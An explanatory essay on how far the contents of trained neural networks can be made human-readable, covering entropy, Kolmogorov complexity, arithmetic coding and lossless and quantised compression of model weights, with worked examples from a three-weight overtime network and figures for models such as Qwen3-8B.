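# Making the contents of trained neural networks human-readable, and the information-theoretic limits on re-encoding them

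## What a trained model contains and what counts as readable

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through long chains of simple arithmetic. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text recoded as numbers and computes how likely each possible next word is. The result depends on numbers inside the network called *parameters* or *weights*. An automatic procedure called *training*, rather than an engineer, sets their values by adjusting them slightly many times using a large body of text.

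The network's parameters hold whatever it retains from its training text. Anyone with the parameter file can print it out, but a reader couldn't understand the printout. The question is whether people can turn what a network has learned into a form they can read, and how long that version would have to be. Reversibly re-encoding the parameters isn't enough, because it keeps all the information without making any of it easier to understand.

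### A network with three weights

Suppose a firm trains a very small network to reproduce its overtime payments. The network takes two inputs, the hours someone worked in a week and the hours in that person's contract. It has three parameters, w₁, w₂ and w₃, and computes in two steps:

h = max(0, w₁ × hours worked + w₂ × contract hours)

payment = w₃ × h

The intermediate number h is an *activation*, a value the network computes while it processes a particular input. In a language model, an activation is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The model computes new activations at every stage for every piece of text, while its parameters stay the same from one input to the next.

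Training starts from random parameters. In one of the firm's records, someone worked 45 hours on a 40-hour contract and received a payment of 150 dollars. If the network outputs 90 for those hours, the training algorithm computes which direction to move each weight to bring the output closer to 150, moves each one slightly in that direction, and goes on to the next record. Suppose the weights settle at 2, −2 and 15 after many rounds. The same record now gives h = max(0, 2 × 45 − 2 × 40) = 10 and a payment of 15 × 10 = 150. For someone who worked 38 hours on that contract, h = max(0, 2 × 38 − 2 × 40) = 0, so the payment is 0.

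Language models are trained the same way on a far larger scale. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains that the model predicts the next word in a snippet of text, a separate algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct word slightly more likely, and this repeats trillions of times. Martin Wattenberg, a language model researcher at Harvard, compares the process to growing tomatoes, where the gardener waters and weeds but has no idea how the plant works.

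### What the file is

Developers often publish weights in safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, which runs a widely used site for sharing models. Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors* describes the layout. The first eight bytes give the length of a header. The header is ordinary text that lists the name, number type, shape and file position of each *tensor* (a block of numbers arranged in rows, columns or further dimensions). For example, an entry with the type F16, meaning 16-bit numbers, and the shape 1 × 16 × 256 describes 4,096 numbers, which take up 8,192 bytes. The numbers themselves follow the header in one unbroken run of bytes, with no labels or comments in between.

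So a small part of the file, the header, is already readable. Hugging Face's *Metadata Parsing* shows how to fetch it with a small web request, without downloading the rest. The header lists the name and size of every block but contains nothing about what the network learned.

Two convenient reference sizes for published models are 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters. The smaller model is Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its weights are split across several safetensors files, and a 728-byte configuration file specifies the network's overall layout. Qwen lists the whole package at 16.4 gigabytes, which is about two bytes, or 16 bits, per parameter. At 16 bits per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 128 billion bits, or 16 gigabytes.

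The larger example is Mistral Large 4, whose weights the French company Mistral released in October 2026. At 16 bits each, its trillion parameters make 16 trillion bits, or 2 terabytes. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that the model activates 52 billion parameters for each task, about 5 percent of the total.

### Bits, entropy and codes

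A *bit* is the answer to one yes-or-no question, written as 0 or 1. Five bits are enough to identify one of the 32 signs in a teletype alphabet, because five yes-or-no answers have 32 possible combinations. Two theories build on this unit, and *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) compares them in detail.

Claude Shannon's theory, from 1948, concerns messages from a source whose probabilities are known. The *entropy* of such a source is the smallest average number of bits needed to record an outcome. If outcome x has probability p(x), the formula is

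H = Σ p(x) × log₂(1/p(x)).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits per toss, so a good code can record a thousand of its tosses in roughly 470 bits on average. The code saves space by giving shorter codewords to more likely sequences of tosses.

Entropy is a property of a source of messages and reveals little about any single message. Andrei Kolmogorov, one of three mathematicians who independently developed algorithmic information theory in the 1960s, thought that Shannon's measure suited a stream of congratulatory telegrams but couldn't see how to apply it to a novel. A trained model, like a novel, is one particular object. Its *Kolmogorov complexity* is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it and then stops. A string of a million zeros and the first million binary digits of π both have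 very low complexity, because short programs can print them. A record of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because it has no pattern that would let a program do much better than quote the whole string.

The choice of programming language changes an object's Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, the length of a translator from one language to the other. More seriously, no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of arbitrary strings. Any program that prints the object gives an upper bound, but a shorter one may exist.

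The two measures can differ enormously for the same file. Suppose a sender tosses a fair coin to choose between Qwen3-8B and Mistral Large 4, and the receiver already has copies of both. The sender can identify the chosen model with one bit, which is the entropy of this source. A program that printed either file from scratch would presumably be billions of bits long. Grünwald and Vitányi point out that a source with only two possible messages never has an entropy above 1 bit, however complex the messages are. Anyone who gives a figure for "the information in a model" therefore needs to say what the receiver already has.

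A code is *lossless* if the receiver can recover the original exactly, as when "a million zeros" replaces the zeros themselves. It is *lossy* if the receiver can recover only an approximation, as when 2.013 is rounded to 2. Both kinds are commonly used for model weights. Mistral released the full weights of its large model along with what Stanciuc calls a quantised version, which stores parameters at lower precision and fits on four graphics processors.

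None of these quantities depends on meaning. Shannon wrote that the "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem", and Kolmogorov's measure is the same whether or not anyone can follow the shortest program. Compressing a file to half its length can make it harder to read.

### Transcribed, described, understood

"Readable" can mean at least three things, and the overtime network is small enough to pull them apart. In a common 16-bit format its weights look like this on disk:

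0100000000000000 1100000000000000 0100101110000000

Converting those 48 bits to "2, −2, 15" *transcribes* the network. A computer does this instantly and without losing information, and the method works equally well on 128 billion bits. But someone given only the three numbers learns nothing about overtime, and someone who also has the two formulas still has to do some algebra.

To *describe* the network is to state in sentences what it holds or does. Each hour beyond the contract raises h by 2, and each unit of h adds 15 dollars, so the description is that the network outputs 30 dollars for every hour worked beyond the contract, and zero if there are none. The number 30, the firm's overtime rate, is the product of two weights and appears nowhere in the file.

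A person *understands* the network when they can use what they know to predict its output or reason about it. Given the sentence about 30 dollars, a manager can work out that 52 hours on a 40-hour contract produce 360 dollars, and that cutting all contracts from 40 hours to 38 would add 60 dollars a week for everyone who still works 40 or more. The description "The second weight is the negative of the first" is also accurate, but most managers could do nothing with it.

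Descriptions can also be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. "The output is 30 dollars for every hour over 40" fits the records of all full-time staff. But for a part-timer who works 25 hours on a 20-hour contract, it predicts 0 dollars, while the network outputs 150. An explanation is *faithful* if it matches what the model computes, not just its output on the cases someone tested.

Researchers can transcribe a large network completely, but they mostly can't explain it or predict its behavior. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) observe that researchers can inspect every weight and elementary operation of a trained network, yet they report that neither they nor anyone they know can say how it tells a cat from a dog. They suspect that no compact account could explain how networks perform complex tasks. Quanta Magazine reaches much the same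 conclusion about language models. Anyone with the model file can record all its parameters and activations, but those numbers don't explain the model and are little help in predicting how it will respond to a new prompt.

An old standard for understanding a model, which Lipton (2016) calls *simulatability* in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, requires more than a description in sentences. A person should be able to take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. The overtime network meets this standard because it has only three multiplications. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) suggests that the limit for a person of normal cognition may be low, giving as examples a linear regression on at most two variables or a decision tree two levels deep with four end points.

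Language models are far from meeting that standard. They need very roughly one multiplication per active parameter for each *token* (a word or piece of a word) they produce. At one multiplication a second, working nonstop, a person would need about 250 years to produce one token with the 8-billion-parameter model, and around 1,650 years with Mistral Large 4, which has 52 billion active parameters. Lipton concedes that "reasonable time" is subjective, but thinks the limits of human cognition keep the ambiguity to only several orders of magnitude. If an hour is reasonable, the smaller model takes more than two million times too long. Lipton also doubts that any type of model is inherently readable. A deep enough decision tree or a long enough list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network, so by this standard a model's size matters more than its type.

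Later researchers kept the word "simulatability" but changed the test. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) uses it to mean the degree to which someone who has an explanation can correctly predict the model's outputs. The predictor no longer has to carry out the arithmetic. In one version of the test, the person sees an input and the explanation and predicts the output. In another, the person sees a worked case (45 hours, a 40-hour contract, 150 dollars, the explanation) and predicts the output if the contract changes to 38 hours. This is close to "understood" as defined above, and a large model could pass the test on some range of inputs. However, anyone familiar with payrolls might guess 210 dollars from the numbers alone, in which case the right answer would be little evidence about the explanation. The paper warns of the same problem when language models replace the human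 predictor, since they can bypass the explanation.

### The file, the function and the knowledge

It also matters whether a person is trying to read a network's *file*, which is one particular set of numbers, or its *function*, the relation between inputs and outputs that those numbers produce. Many files can produce the same function. Changing the overtime network's weights from 2, −2, 15 to 3, −3, 10 changes the file but leaves every output the same, because 2 × 15 and 3 × 10 are both 30. A question such as "what does the 15 mean?" therefore has no good answer. Lipton uses the term *decomposability* for the requirement that every input, parameter and calculation have its own intuitive explanation. The overtime network is easy to simulate by hand, but its individual weights don't meet this requirement.

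Kolmogorov complexity applies to functions as well as files. The complexity of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it, regardless of which weights the function came from. To check that a program reproduces a file, it is enough to run the program and compare its output with the file. Grünwald and Vitányi note that checking a program against a function would require comparing the two on every possible input, and there can be infinitely many. A language model with limited input length accepts only finitely many texts, but still far too many to test them all. Without a proof, a claim that some short program does exactly what a model does therefore rests on a sample of inputs.

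*Knowledge* is different again, because it concerns the world outside the network. The weights 2, −2 and 15 hold the fact that this firm pays 30 dollars for an hour of overtime. A network that answered written questions about the firm's pay policy could hold the same fact while computing a different function. Lipton makes a related distinction between asking how a model works and asking what else we can learn from it.

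A medical case that he takes from Caruana and colleagues shows how easily a reader can mistake a description of a model's function for knowledge about the world. Their model for predicting the risk of death from pneumonia gave a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. "Asthma lowers the predicted risk" was a correct description of the function, but it would have been dangerous to read it as a statement about disease, because patients with asthma had died less often as a result of more aggressive treatment. The model had picked up a fact about hospital care, and no one could have recognised this from the weights or the predictions without knowing how the hospitals treated those patients.

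It is also hard to locate a piece of knowledge within a language model's file. Researchers have traced certain facts to particular components by recording activations from one prompt and inserting them into the model's processing of another. But Quanta Magazine reports that even when there is strong evidence for a concept's location, editing a different part of the model sometimes changes the model's knowledge of that concept.

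## What re-encoding preserves and what it cannot shrink

Rewriting a model file in another code, whether hexadecimal digits or English sentences, changes its length and appearance. A few theorems, most provable in a few lines, establish what stays the same and how short the result can be. Their assumptions matter as much as their conclusions, because it is easy to infer more about trained models than the theorems support.

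### Entropy and length

Suppose a source produces each file x with probability p(x), and a reversible code maps each x to its own y. Each y then has the same probability as its x. Entropy depends only on these probabilities, so it doesn't change.

Shannon proved a more general version in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), for machines with a finite memory that read one stream of symbols and write another. The output never has more entropy per second than the input. If another machine can recover the original stream from the output, no entropy was lost. A lossy step such as rounding can lower the entropy.

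Shannon's source coding theorem says that the average length of a code's codewords is never below the entropy of the source, and that the best code comes within one bit of it. The theorem applies to codes in which the receiver can always tell where each codeword ends. A simple way to ensure this is a *prefix code*, in which no codeword is the beginning of another. In one of Shannon's examples, a source emits the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 take 1.75 bits per letter on average, which is exactly the entropy, whereas codewords of equal length would take two bits per letter.

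To prove the lower bound for prefix codes, think of each codeword as the opening digits of a binary fraction between 0 and 1. The codeword 10 covers every fraction that starts with 0.10, which is the stretch from 1/2 to 3/4. In general a codeword of l bits covers a stretch of width 2^(−l). Two stretches could overlap only if one codeword began another, so in a prefix code the widths add up to at most 1:

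Σ 2^(−l(x)) ≤ 1.

This is Kraft's inequality. Now subtract the average length L from the entropy H:

H − L = Σ p(x) × log₂(2^(−l(x)) / p(x)).

Since log₂ t is never more than (t − 1)/ln 2, the right-hand side is at most (Σ 2^(−l(x)) − 1)/ln 2. This expression is zero or negative by Kraft's inequality, so L is at least H. Giving each x a codeword of log₂(1/p(x)) bits, rounded up, brings L within one bit of H. Coding N symbols at a time spreads that extra bit over the whole block.

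The theorem assumes that the sender and receiver know the probabilities and agree on a code before they know the message. It also bounds only the average codeword length. A code can represent one chosen file with a single bit, as long as it gives other files longer codewords.

### The counting argument

A different bound doesn't depend on probabilities. A prefix code for all 2^n strings of n bits shortens fewer than a fraction 2^(−c) of them by c bits or more. For a saving of 20 bits, that is less than one string in a million. The bound holds because each string shortened this much has a codeword of at most n − c bits, which covers an interval between 0 and 1 at least 2^(−(n−c)) wide. These intervals can't overlap, so at most 2^(n−c) of them fit, and the actual number is smaller because the codewords for the remaining strings take up some of the space.

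The same reasoning works for Kolmogorov complexity, with programs in place of codewords. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) drops the prefix requirement and counts the short programs. There are only 2^(n−c) − 1 programs with fewer than n − c bits, so at least 2^n − 2^(n−c) + 1 strings of n bits have no program that short.

It would be a mistake to conclude that trained weights can't get much shorter. The argument counts all possible strings, most of which look like coin tosses, and training doesn't pick a file at random from among them. The overtime network's weights, 2, −2 and 15, fill 48 bits in a 16-bit format. But they are all whole numbers between −15 and 15, so one bit for the sign and four for the size are enough:

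00010 10010 01111

That is 15 bits instead of 48, provided the receiver knows the new format. But the counting argument rules out a method that shortens every file. A prefix code that saves bits on trained weights has to lengthen some other strings of the same size.

### New languages and further processing

Even a language designed for describing neural networks can shorten their descriptions by at most a constant that does not depend on the network. This follows from the *invariance theorem*. Let p be the shortest program that produces a file in language A, and let s be an interpreter for A written in language B. Then s followed by p is a program in B that produces the same file. The shortest program in B is therefore longer than p by at most the length of s, plus a few bits to mark where s ends. Swapping A and B gives the bound in the other direction. *The Limits of AI Explainability*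 (Rao, 2025) gives essentially this proof and builds on it to show that any explanation significantly simpler than a model must differ from the model on some inputs.

The theorem assumes that both languages can express any computation, and the constant depends on the languages but not on the file. If the interpreter takes up a megabyte, the choice of language can change a file's complexity by at most about 8 million bits, which is less than a hundredth of a percent of Qwen3-8B's 128 billion bits. But the interpreter can be much larger. Someone could design a language in which the single letter Q prints all of Qwen3-8B. The theorem still holds, because an interpreter for that language has to contain the model.

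A similar argument holds for reversibly re-encoding a single file, where entropy doesn't apply. If short programs convert the file to the new code and back, its Kolmogorov complexity changes by at most about the length of those programs.

The *data-processing inequality* concerns what one thing reveals about another. Write H(T|W) for the uncertainty that remains about T, on average, once someone knows W. The information that W carries about T is the reduction in uncertainty,

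I(T;W) = H(T) − H(T|W).

Shannon gives the example of a channel that carries 1,000 random bits a second and flips one in a hundred. It delivers 919 bits of information a second, not 990, because the receiver doesn't know which bits are wrong, and that uncertainty amounts to 81 bits a second.

Now let T be the training text, W the weights, and E an explanation that someone computes from the weights alone. Extra knowledge never increases uncertainty on average, so H(T|E) ≥ H(T|W,E). And since E comes from W alone, anyone who has W learns nothing more about T from E, which means that H(T|W,E) = H(T|W). Together these give H(T|E) ≥ H(T|W), and therefore

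I(T;E) ≤ I(T;W).

No explanation of the weights can carry more information about the training text than the weights do. Grünwald and Vitányi show that the same limit holds for individual strings, to within a small error.

The assumption that E comes from the weights alone can easily fail. For example, a doctor who explains why the pneumonia model assigns asthma patients a low risk draws on knowledge of hospital care that the weights don't contain. The inequality also doesn't account for how hard the information is to extract. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that Shannon's and Kolmogorov's theories both assume observers with unlimited computing power. A reader with limited time may learn far more from a processed version than from the original.

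### English as a code

English text is also a code, and its capacity depends on how predictable it is. If all 26 letters and the space were equally likely, each character would carry log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits. Real English carries much less, because a reader can often guess what comes next.

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon measured the entropy of English by having a person read part of a passage and guess the next character until they got it right. When the person could see the previous 100 characters, the first guess was correct 80 times out of 100. From the number of guesses each character took, Shannon calculated that the entropy was between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character, and settled on roughly one bit.

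A language model can play the same game by giving a probability for every possible next token. If the actual next token had probability p, it takes log₂(1/p) bits to encode. The average number of bits per token is an upper bound on the entropy, because a code built on imperfect probabilities is longer on average than the ideal one. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) reports 3.7 bits per token for Llama-3.3-70B on 925 Reddit stories. At three to four characters per token, that is 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character, close to the 1951 estimate.

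More recent models do better. Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, tested 80 models on new text, collected in July 2026, so that the models were unlikely to have trained on it. The best model, Gemma-4-31B, needed 0.73 bits per byte for English fiction, 0.60 for news and 0.56 for encyclopedia articles. An ordinary English character takes one byte, so these figures are close to bits per character. The base version of Qwen3-8B needed 0.82, 0.69 and 0.66. These figures exclude the bits needed to send the language model itself, which the receiver must already have.

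The true entropy may be even lower. Tan and colleagues fitted a curve to their results that levels off near 0.5 bits per byte for fiction and news as models grow, although better models could easily change this extrapolation. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, found that the number of bits needed per character of web text was still falling slowly after about 10,000 characters of context, with no sign of a plateau, although it seemed to level off for poems.

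These rates determine how much English it takes to hold a file. If English has an entropy of h bits per character, Shannon's theory implies that only about 2^(hL) texts of length L are at all likely, out of the vastly larger number of possible strings. To give each of the 2^N possible files of N bits its own ordinary-looking text, 2^(hL) has to be at least 2^N. So

L ≥ N/h.

At one bit per character, an N-bit file takes about N characters of English. At 0.6 bits per character it takes about 1.7 times as many, so N is if anything a low estimate. A hexadecimal digit carries log₂ 16 = 4 bits, so the same file takes only N/4 digits. English takes more characters because it is predictable, which makes it easy to read but limits how much information each character carries. Qwen3-8B at 16 bits per parameter would fill 32 billion hexadecimal digits or at least 128 billion characters of English. Mistral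 Large 4 would fill 4 trillion digits or at least 16 trillion characters. Compressing the file first would shorten both versions by the same proportion, so the English would still be at least four times as long.

### Arithmetic coding

The bound of N characters would be of little interest if no one knew how to turn a file into English. The standard method is *arithmetic coding*, which *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression* (2026) traces to work by Pasco, Rissanen and Guazzo between 1976 and 1980. It normally turns text into bits. The sender and receiver need the same table of probabilities for what comes next, and a small one is enough to show the steps. Every sentence here has five phrases, one from each row:

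| Position | Probability 1/2 | Probability 1/4 | Probability 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | My aunt | The neighbour | Our teacher |
| 2 | planted | watered | picked |
| 3 | the beans | the roses | the tomatoes |
| 4 | behind the shed | by the wall | near the gate |
| 5 | in April | after lunch | before the storm |

To encode "The neighbour planted the roses behind the shed in April", the encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it in proportion to the probabilities in the top row. "My aunt" gets 0 to 0.5, "The neighbour" gets 0.5 to 0.75, and "Our teacher" gets the rest. The encoder keeps the piece for "The neighbour" and divides it in the same way for the next phrase. "Planted" gets the lower half, 0.5 to 0.625. Then "the roses" leaves 0.5625 to 0.59375, "behind the shed" leaves 0.5625 to 0.578125, and "in April" leaves 0.5625 to 0.5703125.

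The width of the last interval is the product of the five probabilities, 1/128 or 2^(−7). Seven binary digits are enough to identify it. The codeword is 1001000, because every binary fraction that begins 0.1001000 lies inside the interval. The receiver divides the interval from 0 to 1 in the same way, finds that the number falls in the piece for "The neighbour", and recovers the rest phrase by phrase.

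A likely sentence ends with a wide interval and needs few digits. The most probable sentence in this table takes 5 bits and the least probable ones take 10. With a language model in place of the table, the total is the sum of log₂(1/p) over the tokens (*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, 2026). Real probabilities are rarely powers of 1/2, so the interval's edges don't line up with whole binary digits. According to *Information Capacity* (2025), the sender rounds up and adds one bit for the whole message, plus a tiny amount for limited precision in the arithmetic. This overhead hardly matters for a long text.

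### Weights written as sentences

Arithmetic coding also works in reverse. Instead of starting with a sentence and finding a number, start with a number and read off the sentence. The overtime network's 15 bits, 000101001001111, make the binary fraction 0.000101001001111, which is about 0.0805 in decimal. The encoder divides the intervals as before and keeps whichever piece contains this number:

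1. 0.0805 lies between 0 and 0.5, so the sentence begins with "My aunt".
2. Within that piece, it lies between 0 and 0.25, which gives "planted".
3. It lies between 0 and 0.125, which gives "the beans".
4. It lies between 0.0625 and 0.09375, which gives "by the wall".
5. It lies between 0.078125 and 0.0859375, which gives "after lunch".

That uses up seven bits. The remaining eight go into another sentence in the same way, and the complete text is:

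> My aunt planted the beans by the wall after lunch. My aunt watered the beans near the gate before the storm.

Anyone with the table can recover the network's weights exactly from the text. In every row, the left-hand phrase stands for 0, the middle one for 10 and the right-hand one for 11. The text gives 0, 0, 0, 10, 10 and then 0, 10, 0, 11, 11. Joining these and splitting the result into groups of five digits gives 00010, 10010 and 01111, which represent the weights 2, −2 and 15.

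It uses more than a hundred characters for 15 bits, well above the one character per bit that ordinary English allows, because the table offers only three phrases at each step. A language model offers tens of thousands of tokens at each step. In *Neural Linguistic Steganography*, Ziegler, Deng and Rush (2019) used GPT-2, an early language model, to hide messages this way. One message, containing a safe's code and directions to it, became a passage about the leaders of North Korea. When the text carried one bit per word, human judges rated it about as plausible as sentences written by people. Encoding Qwen3-8B at that rate would produce 128 billion words of passable prose.

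None of that prose would be about Qwen3-8B, just as the two sentences about the garden have nothing to do with overtime. If someone changes the network's second weight from −2 to 2, the payment for a person who worked 45 hours on a 40-hour contract jumps from 150 dollars to 2,550. In the text, the aunt now plants the beans in April instead of after lunch, and the sentences that follow change too. A reader comparing the two versions would have no reason to suspect a problem with the payroll. They could find it by decoding the weights and doing the arithmetic, but they would then be working with the original file again.

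So a text can be lossless and fluent without describing anything about the model. By the standard of the previous section, such a text is a transcription that uses phrases as digits. Nobody could recover the file from the one-sentence description of the overtime rule, but a manager could use that description to work out next week's pay.

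## How far the weight file can be compressed

The counting argument leaves room for a lossless code to shorten trained weights. How much such a code can save depends mostly on how the file stores each number. Recent language models generally use BF16, a 16-bit format with 1 sign bit, 8 exponent bits and 7 mantissa bits:

weight = (−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 127) × 1.mantissa

The exponent selects a range between two neighbouring powers of two, and the mantissa gives the position within that range. In BF16, the overtime network's third weight, 15, is stored as 0 10000010 1110000. The exponent is 130, which gives 2³ = 8, and the mantissa gives 1.111 in binary, or 1.875, so the weight is 8 × 1.875 = 15.

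### Why 16 bits shrink to about 11

The weights in a layer roughly follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) centred on zero. The exponent records a weight's size only to within a factor of two, and most sizes on a bell curve lie within a few doublings of each other. For a curve with a standard deviation of 1, the shares are:

| Size of the weight | Share of weights | log₂(1/share), in bits |
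|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | 4.5% | 4.5 |
| 1 to 2 | 27.2% | 1.9 |
| 1/2 to 1 | 30.0% | 1.7 |
| 1/4 to 1/2 | 18.6% | 2.4 |
| 1/8 to 1/4 | 9.8% | 3.4 |
| 1/16 to 1/8 | 5.0% | 4.3 |
| 1/32 to 1/16 | 2.5% | 5.3 |
| all smaller ranges together | 2.5% | 6.3 or more for each range |

Encoding an exponent takes about 2.5 bits on average, while BF16 uses 8. Halving every weight in the layer would lower each exponent by one, but the exponents would be distributed in the same proportions, so the average would not change. The sign and mantissa can hardly be compressed, because positive and negative weights are about equally common and the distribution of weights is fairly flat within the range each exponent covers, which makes all mantissas about equally likely.

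Real models come close to this. Zhang, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *70% Size, 100% Accuracy*, measured an exponent entropy of about 2.6 bits in recent language models, and found that only about 40 of the 256 possible exponents ever occur. Adding the sign and mantissa gives a floor of

1 + 2.6 + 7 = 10.6 bits per weight.

Compressing the weights from 16 bits per parameter to about 10.6 would make the file about a third smaller. An 8-billion-parameter model would shrink from 128 billion bits to about 85 billion, and a trillion-parameter model from 16 trillion to 10.6 trillion.

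DFloat11, the format that Zhang and colleagues built on this finding, achieves most of the possible saving. It replaces the exponents with a Huffman code, a prefix code that gives common symbols short codewords, and copies the signs and mantissas unchanged. It shrank Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 16.06 to 11.24 gigabytes, or 11.2 bits per weight. All 15 models tested took between 10.9 and 11.5 bits per weight, and the restored weights matched the originals bit for bit. Part of the remaining saving is lost because each Huffman codeword takes a whole number of bits, and because DFloat11 compresses only the large weight matrices.

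Graphics processors decode variable-length codewords slowly, so *ZIPSERV* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed three-bit codewords. Seven of the eight codewords stand for seven consecutive exponents, and the eighth marks a weight that the file stores in full. Across 3,875 weight matrices from four model families, a window of seven exponents covered 97.1 percent of weights on average. A bell curve alone predicts 97.5 percent, the sum of the first seven rows of the table.

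The floor of 10.6 bits applies to codes that treat each weight separately. Coding neighbouring weights together could go below that floor, but it saves little because they mostly don't resemble each other. *NeuralZip* (Bravo, Horváth and colleagues, 2026) found that coding exponents in pairs saved between 0.007 and 0.235 bits per exponent, and coding them in fours saved at most 0.43. These results don't rule out less local patterns, or a much shorter code that describes the training run instead of its result.

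### Random numbers compress just as well

The saving has little to do with what a model has learned. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) calculated in *LCT* that Gaussian noise rounded to BF16 has an entropy of 10.46 bits per number, including 2.545 for the exponent. They also ran existing compressors on a gigabyte of this noise. DFloat11 shrank it by a factor of 1.48, slightly more than the 1.39 to 1.47 it achieved on trained models.

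Zhu and colleagues also trained a 162-million-parameter language model and compressed its weights during training. The compression ratio was 1.438 at both step 2 and step 3,350, near the end of training. This is limited evidence that the exponents stayed equally predictable, because the method reserves a fixed 3.125 bits per exponent and can't exceed that ratio however predictable they become. Bravo and colleagues measured the entropy of the exponents directly over the first 1,000 updates of four small networks. It stayed fairly stable under two common training algorithms, AdamW and Muon, but rose more under a third, Adam, in three of the networks. Training can therefore affect the exponents, but most of the saving is available at the start of training.

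Some developers publish weights in FP8, which uses 8 bits per number, usually 1 for the sign, 4 for the exponent and 3 for the mantissa. *To Compress or Not?* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives a limit of about 4.67 bits per number for such formats. The paper assumes that training produces weights from a family of distributions that includes the bell curve, and calculates that the exponent then has an entropy of at most 2.67 bits. Adding 1 bit for the sign and 1 for a minimal mantissa gives the limit.

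That last bit is an assumption about how much precision a model needs. A lossless code for FP8 has to keep all three mantissa bits, which raises the limit to 6.67 bits per weight, a saving of 17 percent. This fits the results for their own format, ECF8, which saved 9.8 to 14.8 percent on language models. The exponent entropy of 2.67 bits is also approximate, since the derivation applies a formula for very large weights to weights of every size. Bravo and colleagues measured exponent entropies of up to 3.35 bits in BF16 models.

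### Rounding to fewer bits

Getting far below 10 bits per weight in practice requires *quantisation*, which rounds each weight to one of a small set of values. With b bits per weight, the set has 2^b values. Suppose these are evenly spaced from the overtime network's smallest weight, −2, to its largest, 15. Rounding then changes only the first weight, 2. The correct payment for 45 hours on a 40-hour contract is 150 dollars.

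| Bits per weight | Stored value of the first weight | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.67 | $1,275 |
| 4 | 2.53 | $510 |
| 6 | 2.05 | $182 |
| 8 | 2.00 | $150 |

Information theorists call the number of bits the *rate* and the error the *distortion*. The *rate-distortion function* gives the lowest rate that keeps the average distortion within a chosen limit. *Multi-Bitwidth Quantization for LLMs Using Additive Codebooks* (2026) applies it to language model weights. The lowest rate depends on how distortion is measured. At 6 bits, the first weight is off by only 0.05, but the payment is off by 32 dollars. The same error in the third weight would change the payment by about 50 cents. A good quantiser therefore assigns more bits to the weights that affect the output most.

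A common measure of distortion for language models is the *KL divergence*, the average extra length needed to encode text from the original model using the rounded model's probabilities. Each additional bit per weight halves the spacing between values, which in theory cuts this divergence to a quarter. *QAM-W* (2026) reports a somewhat slower decline, from about 0.1 at 4 bits per weight to 0.003 at 5.5 and 0.001 at 8.1, or roughly a factor of three per bit on average. These figures come from different quantisation methods, so the rate is only a rough guide.

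*On the Expressive Power of Weight Quantization in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that networks lose their ability to approximate arbitrary functions below 1.58 bits per weight. This is log₂ 3, the number of bits needed to specify one of three values. The proposed limit concerns what a network with such coarse weights could compute. Current methods need more bits per weight to preserve the behaviour of an already trained model when they round its weights.

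### How few bits leave behaviour unchanged

Most chatbots choose each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so even the original model's test scores vary from run to run. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh, 2026) uses this variation to define two standards. A rounded model is *task-lossless* if its benchmark scores stay within the normal variation, which in practice meant at least 99 percent of the original average. It is *distribution-lossless* if its next-token probabilities are almost the same as the original's.

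Helcig and colleagues measure the second standard by taking the smaller of the two models' probabilities for each token and adding these up. Suppose the original model gives "beans", "roses" and "tomatoes" probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the rounded model gives 0.55, 0.35 and 0.1. The sum is 0.55 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.95, so the two models could agree on the token at most 95 percent of the time. They aimed for an average of about 0.99.

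The number of bits varied between layers, from 2 to 8. The four main models tested needed 3.3 to 4.7 bits per weight to keep their scores and 5.0 to 6.6 to keep their probabilities. Qwen3-8B needed 4.72 and 5.70 bits per weight, or about 38 billion and 46 billion bits in total. In a check on 6,531 tokens, the 5.70-bit version's top choice matched the original's 98.1 percent of the time. The differences were mostly synonyms and punctuation, with no factual errors.

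A compressed model can match the original's scores and still behave differently. The 4.72-bit version of Qwen3-8B scored as well as the original but wrote 2.2 percent more reasoning text on school mathematics problems, whereas the 5.70-bit version wrote no more than the original. With a nearly uniform 4 bits per weight, the model's average score fell to 97.6 percent of the original's, mainly because its score on one general-knowledge test dropped from 71 to 60.

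Other results show larger losses. Fan and colleagues cite a 4-bit format that cut a model's score on a programming test from 56.0 to 36.2 percent. Zhang and colleagues cite a small reasoning model whose average score fell from 48.8 to 44.3 percent even at 8 bits, although that version also rounded numbers the model computes as it runs, so compressing the weights may not account for the whole loss.

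The choice of grid also affects how many bits are needed. Many quantisers centre their grid on zero, which wastes some of its values when a layer's weights run from, say, −0.8 to 1.2. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Helcig and colleagues reached their 0.99 target at 5.5 bits with grids fitted to the actual range, but needed 7.0 bits with centred ones. A published figure for the bits a model needs is therefore an upper bound that a better code could lower.

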